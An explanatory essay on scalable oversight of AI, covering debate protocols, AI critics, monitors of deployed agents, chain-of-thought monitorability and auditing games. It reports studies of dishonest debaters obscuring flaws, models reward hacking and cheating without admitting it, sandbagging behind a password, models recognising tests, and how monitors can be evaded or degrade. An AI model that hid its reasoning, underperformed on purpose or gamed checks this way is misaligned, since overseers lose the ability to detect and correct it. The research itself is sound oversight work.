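Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime. It isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Alice dishonestly says that it is prime and makes two claims: no number from 2 to 50 divides it, and no number from 51 to 89 divides it. If both claims were true, she would be right, because a number that isn't prime always has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 90. Bob finds that 83 divides 8,051, so he challenges the second claim and wins.

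The same debate could use a 617-digit product of two large secret primes, as in some encryption systems, instead of 8,051. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime but does not reveal the factors, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice makes the same kind of argument. Bob can be sure that one of her claims is false, but he can't tell which. If she makes ten claims in each round and the debate lasts six rounds, he has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the flaw by guessing.

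This is the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how it arose in debates between people. They doubt that the prime-number version would defeat debate in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust an argument whose flaws would be so hard to find. Their physics debates were more worrying because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, and the judge could not distinguish it from an honest one.

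A debater can defend a wrong answer by picking a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer, and the opponent can say only that each step has a small chance of being mistaken.

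A judge cannot solve this by rejecting long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments. Each already contained around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side. For questions like these, the conversion assumption fails even though the debaters are exactly equal. More capable debaters may both see more clearly that the conclusion is false, but neither may be able to show the judge where the argument goes wrong.

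### Limiting the work of the honest side

One response, developed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make the debater who asserts something write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the length of the argument. This is enough to win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The protocol also allows cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing the rest of the debate, so a dishonest debater cannot adjust its answers as it goes along.

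People often disagree about individual steps, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes a study as badly designed. It must also estimate the probability that a person would agree, say three in four. If the opponent disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study. The model wins if the share of raters who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

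In this version, the number of human judgements depends on K, which measures how much small errors in individual judgements can change the final answer. The number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can be very large. For K = 1, the published protocol has the judge sample the disputed judgement 192 × 150² × log 100 times, or about 20 million. Proofs of this kind often use far larger constants than practice requires, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. Still, the theorem only shows how the number of judgements grows, not that it is small.

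Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, that those judgements are right, and that there is a complete argument that people could check and the model could write out. The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can check may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the version an AI can check is short.

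Prover-estimator debate removes the need to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true, but does not have to find the false part. Alice then says whether an estimate is too high or too low and chooses a part to examine in the next round. She earns points only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with human judgement.

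Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob rates each claim 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one claim and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 points in the nine cases out of ten where the claim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can still reject her conclusion, because he also says that exactly one of the ten claims is false. He gets credit for being appropriately unsure, and Alice no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

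Bob's work stays comparable to Alice's only if she splits each claim into few parts. The bound on his work includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. Bob's strategy also uses Alice's abilities many times, so the guarantee requires both debaters to have the same capability.

The main new assumption is stability, meaning that small errors about the parts of an argument must not cause large errors about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing that majority would require overturning a quarter of the positive studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs ten claims all to be true, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each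 claim can add up to a 10% chance of a wrong conclusion.

Stability also affects how much training is needed. The number of debates needed before a model gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Over six rounds, that is about 4,000 debates for ρ = 4 and a million for ρ = 10.

If the only available argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still cannot win on average. The protocol therefore rejects some good arguments to avoid rewarding bad ones. Mathematical proofs are likely to be among those rejected, because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest.

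The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy with a procedure that requires the true answers, which nobody has. It is therefore unknown whether ordinary training would find the strategy. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 version corrects by redefining stability.

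### Experiments with weaker judges

Most experiments on debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and nobody argues back. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote it to the judge, and a tool checked whether each quotation was genuine. In the main comparison, the AI judge was as capable as the debaters, so their only advantage was having read the story.

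| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then tested the conversion assumption directly. They made debaters more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one a second model rated most likely to work. They also compared four debater models of different strengths. As debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew, and the judge became more accurate. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate because there was no equally persuasive opponent to argue the other side.

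This is some of the best evidence for the conversion assumption, but the quotation tool may explain much of the result. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the tool, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct. The debaters had also gone through training that encourages honesty, which may have made them worse at arguing for false answers. If so, the advantage of arguing for the truth came partly from that training and might disappear with a model that was willing to deceive.

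Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used nine sets of questions, including some in mathematics, logic and science. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that same model and three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy, but this comparison favors debate because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

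A judge working alone was a harder baseline for debate to beat. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 became more accurate with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the judge that was as strong as the debaters both did better alone. On questions about an article that only the debaters could see, every judge was less accurate after a debate than when given the article to read. Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found.

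Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a developer would use it. In consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices but also accepted fewer of the right ones. A developer who trained a model on the judge's verdicts would therefore reinforce fewer of the model's mistakes with debate than with consultancy.

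*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain these mixed results. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and another copy said whether it agreed and why. Neither copy had to argue for something it rated as false. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. In the table, each percentage is the share of problems that a model solved by itself. The last column gives the change in the judge's score compared with consultancy, using a measure that does not reward a judge for approving everything.

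| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | no clear change |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | no clear change |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

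The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In the three pairings that benefited, debate mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, and the share they wrongly approved fell by 7 to 10 points.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of those it reached without a critic and 16 to 31% of those it reached with one.

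Debate did not help in some pairings, even though all five models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, a difference that optimists about oversight often rely on. A critic may find it easier to check an answer than to write one and still have nothing to tell a judge who can check it just as well.

Two of the pairings in Elasky and colleagues' study roughly test what happens when both sides move up a generation, though the study was not designed for this. Among the Qwen models, debate gave no benefit with a 35-billion-parameter debater and a 4-billion-parameter judge, but a clear benefit with a 122-billion-parameter debater and a 35-billion-parameter judge. This favours the conversion assumption, though one comparison within one model family cannot establish a trend.

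Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique takes less effort than a debate, but the theory behind debate relies on several rounds to narrow a dispute to something a much weaker judge can settle. The judges in this experiment could check many of the objections themselves, so the results are weak evidence about judges who could not.

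Other recent results also depend on who is judging. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, worked through their disagreements together instead of trying to beat each other. Compared with ordinary debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. A weak judge may find an agreed explanation easier to follow. However, if the models agree because they made the same mistake, or because both want to mislead the judge, neither will object, so the cooperative format relies more on the models' loyalty than debate does.

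In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people and weaker models judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the people, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance. AI judges are therefore an uncertain guide to how debate would work with people, and in this case they made it look worse than it was. Khan and colleagues also found that people judged debates more accurately than AI models did.

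### Critics that help a human judge

If one good critique provides most of the benefit, a person might need only an AI critic. In an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer difficult questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it, which suggested that even an unreliable assistant can help. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), people who read AI critiques alongside summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working unaided.

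Such results show that a critic is useful today, but not whether it will keep up with the model it criticises. Saunders and colleagues addressed that question by comparing how well the same model could produce a good answer, recognise a flawed one, and explain the flaw to a person.

This comparison tests the conversion assumption because a more capable model gains all three abilities, but they help different sides. Better production makes the model's output harder to fault, while better explanation helps the person checking it. Recognition limits how much an honest critic could reveal. Suppose a model writes 100 flawed summaries, recognises the flaws in 40 of them, and can explain the flaws in 25 of those. In the other 15, the model has information about its own errors that never reaches the person, which corresponds to the shortfall that Saunders and colleagues found. If explanation improved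 more slowly than recognition, this group could grow even while the critiques got better.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan calls methods that use AI to improve human feedback in this way "amplified oversight". The aim is for people to judge each output as they would if they understood all the reasons behind it, good and bad, and had unlimited time to think. This is demanding because the person and the AI helpers together must be able to understand and weigh whatever considerations led the model to its output. The helpers must do this again for each more capable model.

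Barnes and Christiano give a reason to think that a model will sometimes be unable to give an argument that a weaker judge can check. Long experience can make an expert justifiably confident in an answer even when they can't give an argument that a layperson could check. A model may likewise have learned patterns from its training data that it cannot lay out as steps in an argument. For such questions, people would have to trust the model's judgement and so assume that it is loyal, an assumption that debate and critics were supposed to make unnecessary.

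### Shared errors and exploited helpers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues object in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that a critic cannot point out a mistake that it makes itself. This is a particular problem for debate because Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both debaters, to keep them equal. Two copies of one model have the same blind spots, so competition between them cannot expose an error that neither can see. Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes to their own. Kenton and colleagues suspected a related bias when their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as less persuasive than its general ability would suggest.

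One reply is that two copies of a model can make different mistakes when they do different jobs. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic caught many of the proposer's errors even though both were the same model. But the remaining mistakes fit the objection, because when critics were wrong, they had mostly approved a bad solution and only rarely invented a fault in a good one. Every judge came from the same developer as the debaters, so the experiment could not show whether a judge from another developer would have caught more.

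Another reply is to use models from different developers, which reduces shared errors but doesn't remove them. For example, in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the best human review. But AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did. A first AI reviewer may therefore be worth more than a human one, while a second adds less than a second human would.

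FAR.AI, a research organisation, raised a different problem in 2023. AI models are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them, so training a model to win a helper's approval may reward outputs that exploit the helper's weaknesses. A more capable main model could make this worse, because it can find weaknesses that nobody knew about. Khan and colleagues' consultancy results are a mild case. Selecting the most persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate, although nobody had told the consultant to look for the judge's weaknesses.

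Debate is one response to such tricks, because it rewards the opponent for pointing them out. In the same study, it reversed the effect of persuasion. A developer can also keep training the helper as the main model improves, but Irving and colleagues describe how that could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest, gradually lose the ability to spot lies because there are none to spot, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Keeping some earlier, less honest opponents in the training might prevent this, but is not guaranteed to.

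The experiments by the Khan, Kenton and Elasky teams could not show whether this happens, because none of them trained models on the results of debates. Khan's team selected the best of at most 16 arguments, whereas reinforcement learning can try millions. Kenton's team selected the best of four, which made debaters more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate.

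## AI monitors that watch deployed agents

Debate and AI critics help a judge decide whether an answer is right. But AI agents also run programs, change files and send messages, so they can do harm before anyone has judged their work. AI control is a set of techniques for getting useful work from an agent that may be misaligned, with goals that may differ from what people want. Developers restrict what the agent can do and have other models watch it, often including a weaker model they have more reason to trust. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), presents control as a response to the fact that current alignment methods can't ensure safe behaviour as systems become more capable.

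AI control explicitly rejects the access assumption by treating the stronger model as untrusted. Only the monitor has to be loyal, and a weaker model is easier to trust partly because it is less able to carry out a hidden plan. Control still depends on the conversion assumption, because each time the agent improves, the monitor has to keep pace while remaining weak enough to trust.

In practice, developers often replace the weak monitor with a strong one. It is now typical for one frontier agent to monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI uses a frontier reasoning model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. This closes the capability gap, but the monitor can no longer be assumed loyal, and it may share the agent's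 blind spots.

OpenAI's review also comes about 30 minutes after the event, and Anthropic reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after they end. Monitors like these can uncover harm and help people limit it, but they can't block the first harmful action.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a task before it acts or answers), or both. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing. The deletion could be reasonable tidying or cheating. If the agent has just written that removing the test is the quickest way to pass, a monitor that reads the chain of thought can identify the deletion as cheating.

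*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why a model might write down something so incriminating. When developers train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, they reward the final result and generally don't reward or penalize the reasoning itself. Training improves the reasoning only to the extent that it leads to better results, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave.

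A monitor can catch a more capable agent if it can read the agent's plans. This advantage lasts only as long as the plans appear in the text the monitor reads, and the monitor can't control whether they do.

### Evidence that could disappear

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for UK AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examined how long such advantages are likely to last. The team interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities, reviewed the literature, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They concluded that current oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode" unless somebody intervenes, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate.

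Monitoring relies on properties that today's systems happen to have. Models mostly reason in readable text, store their memories as text, and have limited ability to game tests. Developers could change any of these for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance to make a model faster.

The researchers rated the likelihood and severity of each form of degradation. Taylor's summary on LessWrong defines "likely" as a 55 to 75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The ratings are expert judgements and don't cover systems far more capable than people. In a personal comment, Taylor calls present oversight fairly decent, since people can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, but suspects that they are "playing on easy-mode today".

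*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several threats to readable reasoning that come from training. Developers may train a model against its monitor, or accidentally let the model's reasoning influence its grade. Even if they grade only the output, training can still change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. The paper itself identifies another threat, a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants.

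In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) say that monitoring written reasoning works only if five conditions all hold.

| Condition | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | It reasons in its internal states instead |
| People can read the reasoning | The language drifts or becomes compressed |
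| The text reflects how the model reached its answer | The model makes up a justification afterwards |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or colludes with the agent |
| The reasoning reveals more than the actions do | The reasoning is too poor to help |

A more capable monitor mainly helps with the fourth condition. The first three depend largely on the agent and how its developer built and trained it. This is a problem for the conversion assumption, because an advance that reaches both the monitor and the agent may improve the monitor's judgement while leaving it less to judge.

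There are signs that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. It could also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still considered the model's reasoning legible and informative. These findings come mostly from the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat, and the lack of standard measures makes it hard to compare models across companies.

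UK AISI tested models for cheating, which means pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, and every model attempted it. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

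Monitoring can also fail simply because the developer hasn't switched the monitor on. After a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Taylor and colleagues also think that developers could have prevented some past failures with techniques they already had.

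### What the experts disagreed about

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes several of the experts' disagreements over how serious the losses would be and what could replace the missing evidence.

One question is whether models will switch from written to latent reasoning, working through problems in their internal state without putting the steps into words. If they do, one of the strongest sources of oversight disappears, and no improvement to a text-reading monitor can bring it back. Davies and Bearman note that no frontier model has been confirmed to work entirely this way, but they see a commercial motive, since having to express everything in language may limit a model's speed and ability. The change could also be gradual, as some designs keep the written reasoning but let the model do more of its thinking without it. Media reports attributed such a design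 to GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

The experts also disagreed about whether developers could prevent harm by monitoring actions and adding control measures, without seeing the agent's reasoning. A control system can block a suspicious action, reverse it, or make the agent try again. If this is enough, a developer can deploy an agent without first showing that it is aligned; otherwise, the developer needs much stronger evidence beforehand.

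The case for monitoring only actions is strongest where a harmful action is easy to recognize, as when an agent copies a file of passwords that its task does not require. It is weaker for programming and research, where sabotage and an honest mistake can produce the same line of code. *Loss of Oversight* calls action-only monitoring a floor for oversight that is insufficient by itself. That seems right for the work developers most want to delegate to agents, which is long, complicated and hard for people to follow.

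Some of the evidence gathered before deployment comes from honeypots, which are staged situations that give a misaligned model an opportunity to misbehave. The experts also disagreed about how much good behaviour in a honeypot proves, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Developers could also train the agent itself to support oversight, by being honest about what it has done or by making its reasoning clearer. Many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, this could become central to oversight as written reasoning becomes less informative. They disagreed about whether the trained behaviour would persist in real use. If it did, the conversion assumption would be much more plausible, because a more capable agent could give a more useful account of its own work. But people would then be relying on the agent's loyalty, which control was meant to make unnecessary.

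Opinions also differed on how far AI systems will come to use concepts that people don't have, and on how much that would matter. An AI monitor might understand such concepts when no person could. People would then have to trust the monitor's translation, so its loyalty would matter more.

None of these disputes is settled, and the answer to one affects how much another matters. Whether action monitoring is enough matters much more to a developer who expects latent reasoning to spread than to one who expects written reasoning to survive.

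### What a stronger monitor adds

If the evidence survives and both sides become more capable, whether the monitor keeps pace depends on how much each side improves. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring.

The researchers planted flaws in mathematics and programming tasks and trained models until the models exploited them. In one set of problems, the correct answer appeared at the start of the question, disguised as an identification number. The researchers could tell which responses depended on a flaw by changing or removing it and checking whether the response still succeeded. They then had a monitor read the model's reasoning and judge whether the model had really solved the problem.

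To study the effect of scale, Wang and colleagues used eight models that had learned to exploit the mathematics tasks, and monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, all from the Qwen2.5 family. Larger monitors did better in every setting, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor added little over the 14-billion one, given that it was five times the size. Stronger models were harder to catch, which the researchers attribute to the models' better reasoning.

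The experiment suggests that both conversion rates defined earlier, a for the monitor and b for the agent, are positive, but a shrinks as monitors grow. If b does not shrink as fast, each further generation favours the agent. Wang and colleagues did not put the two rates on one scale, so their results don't show when further generations start to favour the agent.

The experiment also favoured the trusted side, because the monitored models were much smaller than the largest monitor. A developer that deploys its best model as an agent has no larger model to monitor it. When a 3-billion-parameter model learned to exploit programming tasks, even a monitor more than ten times its size had an F1 score below 0.1. The F1 score combines the share of cases that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect monitor scores 1. In mathematics, the monitor's score levelled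 off near 0.7. The monitors were general-purpose models following fixed instructions, so training them for the job might have improved these scores.

The largest monitor did well when exploiting a flaw required several steps of calculation, because the monitored model had to write the steps down, but badly when no calculation was needed. This fits the first of Davies and Bearman's conditions. It also explains why the disclosure about GPT-6 Astra matters, since fewer kinds of misconduct will need visible steps as models learn to do more without writing.

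Wang and colleagues also tested a signal that doesn't depend on a stronger monitor. They cut a model's reasoning short at various points, made it answer, and recorded how early it could collect the reward. A model that exploits a flaw usually needs little of its reasoning to do so. In the two tests just described, this method scored close to 1 in mathematics and about 0.6 in programming. The improvement came from a better measurement and required no gain in any model's general ability. The method works poorly on multiple-choice questions and other tasks where a model can guess the answer. The researchers also expect that using the score as a training target would teach the model to defeat it.

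*The Oversight Gap* adds to the case for better measurements because it found no detectable link between nine models' general capability and their performance as monitors. The monitors had to decide whether an assistant serving several customers had revealed one customer's data to another. In the easiest cases, the assistant gave the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address.

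Seven of the models repeated the easiest cases with one extra instruction sentence telling them to check whether the value was of the right kind. Their average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. The remaining gap is unexplained, and greater capability might reduce it.

In harder cases, the wrong value was of the right kind, so the monitor could not detect the leak from a single record without something to compare it with. The researchers varied the evidence and the instructions, and measured the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocked and the share of harmless replies it approved.

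| Evidence available to the monitor | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run with different data from the other customer | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

Monitors that had one record and a rule, and were told to imagine the second run, performed at chance. The last row covers six models. Evidence and instructions helped far more together than separately. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they gave code reviewers better tests.

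For the conversion assumption, this means that greater general ability may do little to help a monitor that doesn't know what to look for. But the models tested, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are much less capable than the agents that developers now deploy. The study also didn't test whether more capable agents are better at evading monitors, because no agent was trying to hide the leaks.

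Wang and colleagues found that larger monitors did better, which seems to conflict with this. But they compared sizes within one model family and gave every monitor a checklist. One reading that fits both studies is that capability helps once a monitor has suitable instructions and evidence, and that the benefit then tapers off.

*The Oversight Gap* also gives a limit that applies to monitors of any capability. Let TV, the total variation distance, measure how different the records of harmful and harmless behaviour are. It is 0 if the two kinds of record are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. For a monitor that reads one record at a time,

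$$\text{average of the two rates} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}$$

Suppose an agent's written reasoning makes TV equal to 0.8, so that the best possible monitor scores 90%. If a new agent writes down less of its reasoning and TV falls to 0.4, the best possible score falls to 70%. A monitor that used to score 85% can't return to that level, however intelligent it becomes. Only more evidence, such as a second run of the same task, can raise the limit. But an agent that realises someone is checking may behave differently on the second run.

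Better instructions are also limited because someone has to know in advance what to compare. When a reply could leak data in two places, monitors that compared only the expected place caught 99.7% of leaks there and 1.4% of leaks in the other. Monitors told to react to any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the other place but also flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic. Instructions that worked for leaks did not transfer reliably to a test for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Monitors with a second run and a rule averaged 83.9% on that test, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

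False alarms matter because people have to review them. In 10,000 harmless sessions, the narrow check would raise about 90 false alarms, based on its measured false-alarm rate of 0.9%, and the broad check would raise about 7,570. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries of monitored sessions a week. At that pace, if each summary covered one alarm, reviewing the false alarms alone would take three weeks for the narrow check and nearly five years for the broad check.

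## AI agents that audit and interpret other models

Overseers who have the model itself can learn more than a monitor that only reads its text. They can record the network's internal activations, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. They can also run the model thousands of times, write the opening words of its replies, or retrain a copy. The model can do none of this to its overseers, and becoming more capable does not by itself give it the means. Methods that use a model's internals are called white-box, and methods that use only its inputs and outputs are called black-box.

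This advantage differs from the one in the access assumption, which concerns who has a new capability. Here both sides may have equally capable AI, but only one can look inside the other. If this is useful enough, the conversion assumption could hold even when an advance reaches both sides.

A large network contains billions of numbers, too many for a person to read. Researchers have therefore built AI agents to read them, and other agents that question a model at length to find any hidden aims.

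### How an interpretability agent works

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. A network contains many simple units, often called neurons, and each produces a number, called its activation, in response to an input. In an image-recognition network, one neuron might have a high activation whenever a picture contains a wheel.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A simulator, also GPT-4, then uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each word of some text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real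 activations, so a perfect explanation scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

A high score means the explanation predicts when the neuron activates, but it doesn't show what the activation does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or be part of a sentence counter.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments to explain parts of other models. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. If a researcher asks what one unit in an image-recognition network responds to, MAIA often starts by fetching the 15 photographs that activate the unit most. If these show dogs in bow ties, the unit could be responding to the dogs, the bow ties or the combination. MAIA then writes a short program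 that generates a picture of a child in a bow tie and another of a dog without one, and measures the unit's response to each. It can also edit a picture, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse, to test whether that one change affects the response. MAIA revises its hypothesis based on the results and keeps experimenting until it can describe the unit.

MAIA's descriptions predicted the units' behaviour better than those of an earlier method that labelled each unit in a single pass, and often as well as human experts' descriptions did. To limit confirmation bias, MAIA could also prompt a new instance of GPT-4V, which had not seen the earlier hypotheses, to describe the pictures. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that people still had to steer the agent away from confirmation bias and from drawing conclusions from too few images. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language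 Models with Agents* (2026) applies the same cycle of hypothesis, test and refinement to language models.

### Explainers far ahead of their subjects

OpenAI saw its method as promising because it "scales with the pace of AI development", with more intelligent models finding better explanations. This reasoning accounts for improvements in the model doing the explaining but overlooks growth in the model being explained.

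The experiment gave the trusted side a large lead. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, and estimates for GPT-4 are more than a thousand times higher. The vast majority of the explanations still scored poorly. A little over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of those neurons uninteresting.

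The researchers also varied the size of each model, which makes this a better test of conversion than most. Scores rose slowly as the explainer grew but fell sharply as the explained model grew. If the same pattern held for today's models, an advance that reached both sides would leave the overseers understanding less than before, even if the explained model did nothing to resist.

Individual neurons may be the wrong thing to explain, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The OpenAI researchers searched one layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain. Without a stronger explainer, these combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. But a search for what is easiest to explain may miss the parts of the network that matter most for safety.

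The models MAIA studied were even weaker relative to the agent. They were networks that process images and cannot hold a conversation, let alone deceive anyone. A successor described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a generation newer than GPT-4V, the model MAIA used, but it still studies much the same kind of vision model.

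### Auditing games

An audit examines a model's behaviour for aims that its developer did not intend. Researchers test auditors by training a model to have a secret and seeing whether the auditors discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams uncovered a planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in the model's reward. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later that year Anthropic built auditing agents that could repeat the search on the same model as often as researchers liked. Because the target stays fixed while the agents improve, rising success on it would not show how well they can audit stronger models.

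The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game about sandbagging, which means a model hiding what it can do, for instance so that it seems to lack a dangerous ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team of three or four people trained five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Two of the versions underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team of the same size had to identify those two.

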